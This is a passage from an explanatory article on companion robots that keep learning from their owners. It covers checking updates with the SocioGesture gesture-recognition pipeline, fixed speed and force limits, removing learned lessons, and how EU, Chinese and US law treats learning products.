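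The researchers used these ratings to train a model that judges whether a reply is good. It was right 80.7% of the time, and removing ratings from suspicious users raised this only to 82.0%. Training it instead on about 23,000 ratings from paid reviewers, a quarter as many as the users gave, raised it to 88.8%. Even sincere users were unreliable, or at least disagreed with the reviewers, who thought 46% of the replies users had marked inappropriate were good.

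Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller version of the chatbot to imitate the users' side of the conversations. The share of its replies that the judging model approved fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. This drop fits what may have happened to the Russian voice robot, if its developers trained it on its callers' words. Training the smaller version on the chatbot's own earlier replies, which the judging model had sorted into good and bad, raised the share of approved replies to 90.4%. The finished chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor.

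Newer work examines which changes a lesson justifies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a single remark may justify several changes, each under different conditions, or no lasting change. "Harder!" could be a rule about fist bumps with the daughter or just part of an afternoon's game. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that keep their weights fixed and learn from feedback after each task. The weakest feedback it considers is a single yes or no, such as whether a reviewer approves the result. If a parent answers yes to "Was that fist bump all right?", the robot still doesn't know whether the parent liked the force, the timing or the occasion.

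None of these filters suits the daughter's lesson well. She isn't a troll, her six demonstrations agree with each other, and there is no crowd to compare her with. A text filter also can't detect how hard a fist lands. But the robot could measure the force of the new bumps. If they are several times as hard as anything it has done before, it could put the lesson aside and ask a parent.

### From an uncertain clip to a new gesture

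The most complete example of checking an update before release is *SocioGesture*, dated September 2026. It teaches a robot to recognise gestures, not to perform them. The software started with seven, including beckoning, waving, a raised hand for "stop" and holding a phone to the ear. It learned three more, a thumbs up, a handshake and a salute, in this way:

1. A small network on the robot follows 53 points on a person's upper body and hands, and identifies the gesture from about half a second of movement at a time.
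2. If the software is unsure, it saves the video and the movement data for later.
3. A larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, divides the saved videos into single actions and labels them. This produced 271 clips, and the researchers discarded those shorter than three seconds, which left 71.
4. People check the labels. Gemini had labelled 67 of the 71 clips correctly, and the researchers removed the other four.
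5. The researchers train the network on the 67 new clips mixed with the original recordings, a form of rehearsal.
6. They test the new version on people it has never seen, and install it on the robot only after that.

The software measures how unsure it is with a weighted sum:

*uncertainty = 0.5 × indecision + 0.3 × disagreement + 0.2 × (1 − visibility)*

Indecision is high when several gestures seem about equally likely. Disagreement is high when the body's movement suggests one gesture and the hands another. Visibility is how reliably the camera can locate the joints. Suppose somebody half hidden by a door raises an arm, and the clip has an indecision of 0.6, a disagreement of 0.2 and a visibility of 0.7. The uncertainty is 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.42. The software saves every clip with an uncertainty above 0.3, so it keeps this one.

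This saves the reviewers a lot of work, but it also limits which clips they see. If the robot mistakes a raised fist for "stop" and its uncertainty stays low, nobody checks the clip.

The researchers tested the update on five people who weren't in its training data:

| Gestures | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 64.6% | 87.9% |
| The original seven | 98.5% | 98.5% |
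| The three new ones | Not possible | 67.6% |

The old version could not name the new gestures, so the whole improvement comes from them, and the new version still gets about a third of them wrong. The unchanged 98.5% is more reassuring, because it means that learning new gestures such as a salute has not made the robot worse overall at recognizing old ones such as "stop". That figure is an average, though, so the robot could have become slightly worse at one gesture and better at another. A manufacturer would do well to test each safety gesture separately.

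The researchers also tried the full system on a Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid that learned handshakes and high-fives from recordings of people. Five new participants performed each of the ten gestures three times. The robot recognised 146 of the 150 gestures but responded correctly to only 119, or 79.3%. In 29 of the 31 failures it did nothing, because the software lets it act only if its confidence is at least 0.7. It took the wrong action in the other two, so 98.3% of the actions it took were correct. It never approached anybody who had signalled "stop".

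The robot was cautious mostly about the new gestures. It recognised 14 of 15 thumbs up but responded properly to only 6. For a robot that greets visitors, this is clearly the better kind of mistake, although people may think it is ignoring them. The participants performed one clear gesture at a time on request, which made recognition easier than it would be at a family party.

A test for a robot's own movements has to measure the movement, because a reviewer checking only the gesture's name would correctly label all six of the daughter's clips "fist bump" and wouldn't stop the lesson. The manufacturer could have the robot bump a padded artificial hand with a force sensor inside, at various heights, and then shake hands with it to check that the old gesture still works. The hard fist bump would fail at the first attempt. But if the robot stores new movements at home as soon as somebody demonstrates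 them, the manufacturer can't test them first. The robot could try the movement in simulation overnight, though simulated contact is only a rough guide to how a blow feels.

### Limits that no lesson can change

None of the checks so far is certain to catch the daughter's lesson, so the last safeguard should work even if the robot has learned something dangerous. The policy outputs target movements, and separate software, the controller, turns them into motor commands and can keep them within a fixed limit. If the policy outputs a fist speed of 1.5 metres per second and the limit is 0.4, the fist moves at 0.4. This works only if training can't alter the controller. An instruction to "be gentle" in a language model's input can't replace this limit, because the model may not follow it and a new record may contradict it.

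Joint limits keep each joint within a range of angles so that, for example, an elbow can't trap somebody's fingers. Designers can enforce these limits in software or with a solid stop in the joint. They can also limit how fast each joint turns, but the hand can still move quickly when several joints turn together. Suppose the shoulder and elbow can each turn at up to 1 radian (57 degrees) per second, and the straight arm measures 0.6 metres from shoulder to fist and 0.3 metres from elbow to fist. If both joints turn in the same direction at full speed, the shoulder moves the fist at 0.6 metres per second and the elbow adds 0.3, for a total of 0.9. The controller therefore has to limit the speed of the hand as well.

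Speed matters because it largely determines how hard the fist lands. If we treat the contact as a spring, the highest force is:

*peak force = speed × √(moving mass × stiffness)*

In a made-up example with a moving mass of 1 kilogram and a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, the square root of mass times stiffness is 200. Multiplying that by the speed gives the force of the impact. At 1.5 metres per second, the fist hits with 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30-kilogram child. At 0.4 metres per second, it hits with 80 newtons.

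A force limit stops or softens the arm when sensors detect too much pressure. This helps if the robot leans on somebody, but it may react too late to a blow. In this example, the force peaks about eight milliseconds after contact, possibly before the controller has measured it and signaled the motors to stop. So a robot that touches people needs a speed limit even if it has good force sensors.

Fixed limits can also apply to behaviour, such as the thirty-second pause that kept Pepper from talking constantly. *SocioGesture* requires at least five seconds between actions and keeps an approaching robot at least one metre from a person.

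A fixed limit can't account for differences between people. A force of 80 newtons may be fine for an eight-year-old's palm but hurt her grandfather's knuckles. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots need several layers of context-aware safeguards. Zachary Ravichandran warns in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that "even reasonable instructions can lead to harm".

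One way to combine the two is to let lessons lower a limit but never raise it. The grandfather could then teach the robot to touch his hand very lightly, and however much the daughter cheered, the robot would not bump her harder than the manufacturer allows. But a low limit can also keep the robot from pushing hard enough to help somebody out of a chair.

### Taking a lesson back

If the hard fist bump gets past the checks, someone, such as a parent, has to delete it from the robot's library of skills. The robot then goes back to its gentle version, provided the software didn't overwrite that version.

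Deleting a lesson may leave traces of it elsewhere. The robot may have summarized it in memory as "the family likes rough greetings," and the company may have saved the six demonstrations for its next update. To remove the lesson completely, the software would have to record which lesson each summary and training example came from. Otherwise, the parent could delete the fist bump and have it return in an update.

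Software like SPARC's makes this fairly easy because it stores every example separately and uses the stored examples each time, so deleting six of them removes all their influence. Winkle and colleagues had to make a larger correction because vibration from the treadmill was probably blurring the camera's view of runners' faces. They removed facial expressions from the robot's input and retrained it on all the earlier examples without that data, which was possible only because they had kept the examples.

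A lesson in a neural network's weights takes longer to undo. Suppose a company's March update included the six hard bumps and the company finds out in June. It has three options:

- It can restore February's version, which is quick but loses every later lesson as well.
- It can retrain February's version on everything except the six recordings. This keeps the other lessons, but the company must still have all the recordings, know which six to leave out and repeat its tests.
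- It can train the current version further on gentle fist bumps. This is quicker, but the hard bump may return in situations that the new examples don't cover.

### What checking costs

Every check delays learning. A family that teaches its robot a new bedtime phrase won't want to wait months for the robot to use it. *SocioGesture* acknowledges that labelling clips offline and having people verify them limits how quickly the robot can learn from large amounts of data.

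The delay comes partly from the labour of checking. One person can check 71 clips in part of an afternoon. But if a company has 10,000 robots that each save 20 clips a day, and a reviewer needs ten seconds per clip, the checking takes about 556 hours a day, enough work for 70 full-time reviewers. If owners do the checking instead, they may give up, as the psychology student almost did in her early sessions. The dissertation *Integrating learning and collaboration for human robot alignment* makes a similar point, that teaching a robot can be demanding, confusing or arduous even if the robot ends up with a perfect model of what the person wanted.

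Reviewers also have to see what they are checking. SocioGesture's researchers sent their saved clips to a video model in the cloud and then looked at them. In a home, the clips hardest for a robot to interpret could well be the most private, such as somebody crying or half dressed. A company could delete the clips after the check, but then it couldn't remove a bad lesson later by retraining an old version without it. Running the check on the robot itself would protect the family's privacy better, but the model would have to be smaller and would probably be less accurate.

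Finally, a check can reject something harmless because it is unfamiliar. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021) notes that what counts as offensive language typically depends on culture, so it may be very hard to build one filter that works everywhere. Friends in one town may greet each other with an insult that would offend people in the next. The World Economic Forum's *How can we design social robots in the most ethical and equitable way?* (2026) asks which social norms a robot should respect in a multicultural setting, and a company that uses a single filter chooses those norms for all of its customers.

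These drawbacks are easier to accept if checks are stricter for lessons that could do more harm. If the daughter gives the living room a nickname, the robot could use it at once and keep the record at home, because a nickname can hardly hurt anyone and the family can delete it if it causes confusion. A movement that ends in contact with a person, such as her new fist bump, should wait for a parent's approval and a test, and should have a fixed speed limit.

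## What does the law ask of a robot that keeps learning?

A parent's approval, a test and a fixed speed limit are sensible precautions against a robot bumping fists too hard, and some precautions of this kind are becoming legal duties in the European Union. Three EU laws explicitly cover products that keep learning. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, the Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines, and the Product Liability Directive sets out when a manufacturer must compensate someone its product has hurt.

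| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| December 9, 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
| January 20, 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act duties for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to |

The last two dates replace August 2026 and August 2027, when the high-risk duties were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

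### Two rules about learning

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later learns from (a *feedback loop*).

Suppose a robot offers fist bumps mostly to boys and handshakes mostly to girls. Its recordings of fist bumps will show mostly boys, and training on them will strengthen its association between fist bumps and boys. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such feedback loops as one way the data a model receives in use can drift from its training data.

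The six demonstrations come from the daughter, so her lesson doesn't start as a feedback loop. It becomes something like one if the robot bumps harder, she cheers, and the robot counts the cheering as a reward. Even then, a bump that is too hard may not count as a "biased" output. Another part of Article 15 requires protection against attacks that manipulate training data, but she isn't attacking the robot.

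The second rule concerns *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which could make learning impractical if every lesson counted as such a modification. Article 43 therefore exempts changes that the manufacturer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. It gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may need a new assessment.

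A manufacturer might declare that its robot can learn greetings from its owners and that no greeting moves the hand faster than 0.4 metres per second, and explain how the software enforces that limit. Learning a salute within that limit would then be a planned change, but a lesson that raised the limit would not. Because nobody can list every gesture that families will invent, the rule works for a learning robot only if assessors accept a description of the limits instead. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be.

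### Which companion robots are high-risk?

Both rules apply only to high-risk systems, and many companion robots will probably not count as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what it is for.

The product route applies if the AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. Under the Omnibus, a component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

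The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the Omnibus became law, give examples of what counts as a safety component. A vision system that stops an industrial robot when somebody comes near counts, but software that recommends music in a toy doesn't. By the same reasoning, software that chooses a companion robot's jokes wouldn't count, but a network that moves the robot's arm next to a person probably would, because a failure could injure somebody.

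The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the Machinery Regulation, lists six categories of machinery that must have third-party assessment. One covers safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. The last condition excludes many of these robots. If a fixed controller limits the arm's speed, safety doesn't depend on the learned policy. A manufacturer whose robot can't change its safety limits by learning may therefore avoid the high-risk category, even if the robot keeps learning in use. This incentive is reasonable, since such limits are also the best protection when a robot learns something harmful.

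The Omnibus also means that most of the AI Act, including Articles 15 and 43, no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. These must reflect Article 15, among other provisions, but need not reflect Article 43. The rules for high-risk machines should therefore include a duty to limit feedback loops, but the Machinery Regulation's own definition will determine whether a lesson counts as a substantial modification.

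Toys remain directly under the AI Act. The Commission's draft treats a toy as high-risk if it has an AI safety component and falls into a category that needs third-party assessment, even if the manufacturer is allowed to follow official standards and assess the toy itself. The draft also counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so a talking toy's language model could be a safety component because of what it might say to a child, though the draft doesn't give this example.

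The other route depends on use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), AI social companions that work through language are not high-risk as such, but may become so if their makers intend them to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The Familiar, whose model interprets faces and tone of voice, could fall into this group if its maker sells it in the EU and intends it to infer how its owner feels. The duties for this group start in December 2027.

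A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a robot model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether an update trained on a year of recordings from customers' homes would count as such a change. The robot would look the same but could behave quite differently.

### Machines that evolve

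The Machinery Regulation, number 2023/1230, replaces a directive from 2006. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, confirms that it applies from January 20, 2027. Its safety requirements cover more robots than the AI Act's high-risk rules, because most of them don't depend on third-party assessment. Several bear on a robot that learns from its owner:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve.
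- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

A robot that lets a child replace a gentle movement with a dangerous one, as with the hard fist bump, would seem to break the third requirement. The Regulation also requires such machines to respond to people appropriately, and it mentions gestures and facial expressions as well as words.

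The Regulation treats some people who modify a machine as its manufacturer. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the Regulation's definition of substantial modification will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. But people who modify their own machine for private use don't take on a manufacturer's duties, so a family doesn't have to write a risk assessment before teaching its robot a greeting.

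The Regulation might not cover a home robot, because it excludes many electrical household appliances. A robot sold mainly to fold towels looks more like an appliance than one sold to keep somebody company, and NEO is meant to do both. An excluded robot would still have to meet the rules for electrical or radio equipment. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers some of what these rules leave out, and lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider when judging its safety.

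Engineers also have a standard for such robots, ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, which it divides into mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. It excludes toys and medical devices, and it addresses hazards such as harmful contact and wrong autonomous decisions. The International Organization for Standardization has since drafted a revision that extends the standard to service robots more generally. Following the standard is voluntary, but it can help a manufacturer show that it has met its legal duties. The 2014 edition predates robots that run on large language models, so following it would be weak evidence that a robot learns safely.

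### The grandfather's hand

Suppose a family in the EU buys a newly released robot in September 2028, when all three laws apply. The daughter teaches it the hard fist bump. When her grandfather comes to lunch and holds out his fist, the robot bumps it hard enough to break a bone in his finger.

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) matters most to the grandfather, because the other two laws regulate manufacturers and don't themselves provide compensation. Each EU country has to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product and lets him claim compensation even though he didn't buy the robot. He doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but he does have to prove that the robot was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury.

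A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or gain new features after it goes on sale. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. The fact that a robot learned a behaviour from the family it serves is therefore not a complete defence.

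It is also settled that if the robot was defective, the grandfather can recover full compensation from the manufacturer even if the daughter's lesson also contributed to the accident. He may receive less if he was at fault himself, for instance because he urged the robot to hit harder. National law determines whether the parents are liable too, perhaps for failing to supervise their daughter. The Commission proposed separate EU rules on fault and AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

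A court would first have to decide whether the robot was defective, which depends heavily on its design. If nothing limited the speed of its fist, the grandfather has a strong case. He could argue that the robot did not comply with the Machinery Regulation's rule about changes made during learning. If he proves a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A breach of the AI Act's rule on feedback loops would probably help him less, because that rule is aimed at biased outputs rather than physical injury.

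The case is much harder if the robot stayed within a speed limit and the blow injured the grandfather only because he had arthritis. The manufacturer would say that no robot can be safe for every hand. The grandfather would answer that old people are to be expected in a family home, and that the robot could have greeted strangers more gently. A warning in the manual against rough games wouldn't settle the case, because a warning alone can't make a defective product safe.

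The court may also have to decide when the defect arose. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the product was probably not yet defective when it went on sale. Here, it would argue that the robot's fist bump was gentle when it left the factory. But this defence fails if the defect comes from software, including updates, that was still under the manufacturer's control. A lesson delivered in the company's own update seems clearly to fall under this exception. It is less clear whether the exception covers a movement that the daughter recorded at home and that never left the robot. The grandfather's best reply is that the defect was the robot's ability to learn a dangerous blow, which it already had when it went on sale, rather than the lesson itself.

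He may struggle to prove any of this, because the evidence is inside the robot or on the company's servers. If he presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and he shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer that records who taught each movement and which tests it passed would therefore find it easier to defend itself, though the same records could also show that it let the robot keep a movement without testing it.

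If the family's robot had reached the market before December 9, 2026, the 1985 directive would apply. That directive doesn't mention learning, and the manufacturer could more easily argue that the robot was safe when it was sold.

### Rules elsewhere

Outside the EU, the newest rules mostly cover conversation and children, not movements. The British government's consultation on toy safety closed on October 6, 2026, but a consultation doesn't change anyone's legal duties. Toys in Great Britain still come under regulations from 2011, which were made long before soft toys could converse using a language model.

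China has gone further on learning from users. In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, a provider could not train its models on users' conversations without their separate consent, and would have to let users delete their chat history. It would need a guardian's consent for a child's data. A company would therefore have to ask a family before using its bedtime phrases to improve every robot of the same make. These protections cover how the company uses data, so they wouldn't stop a robot from learning a rude phrase from a consenting adult.

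Some US states regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are not talking to a human. California also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

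Neither New York's law nor California's requires anybody to check what a chatbot learns, but memory helps determine which products they cover. New York's definition includes remembering earlier conversations and preferences to personalise later ones, and California's includes the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions. California exempts simple voice assistants that neither sustain such a relationship nor do anything likely to provoke an emotional response. A talking robot that remembers the family's jokes and greets each person differently is therefore more likely to be covered than one that forgets its owner every evening, which might fall outside both laws.
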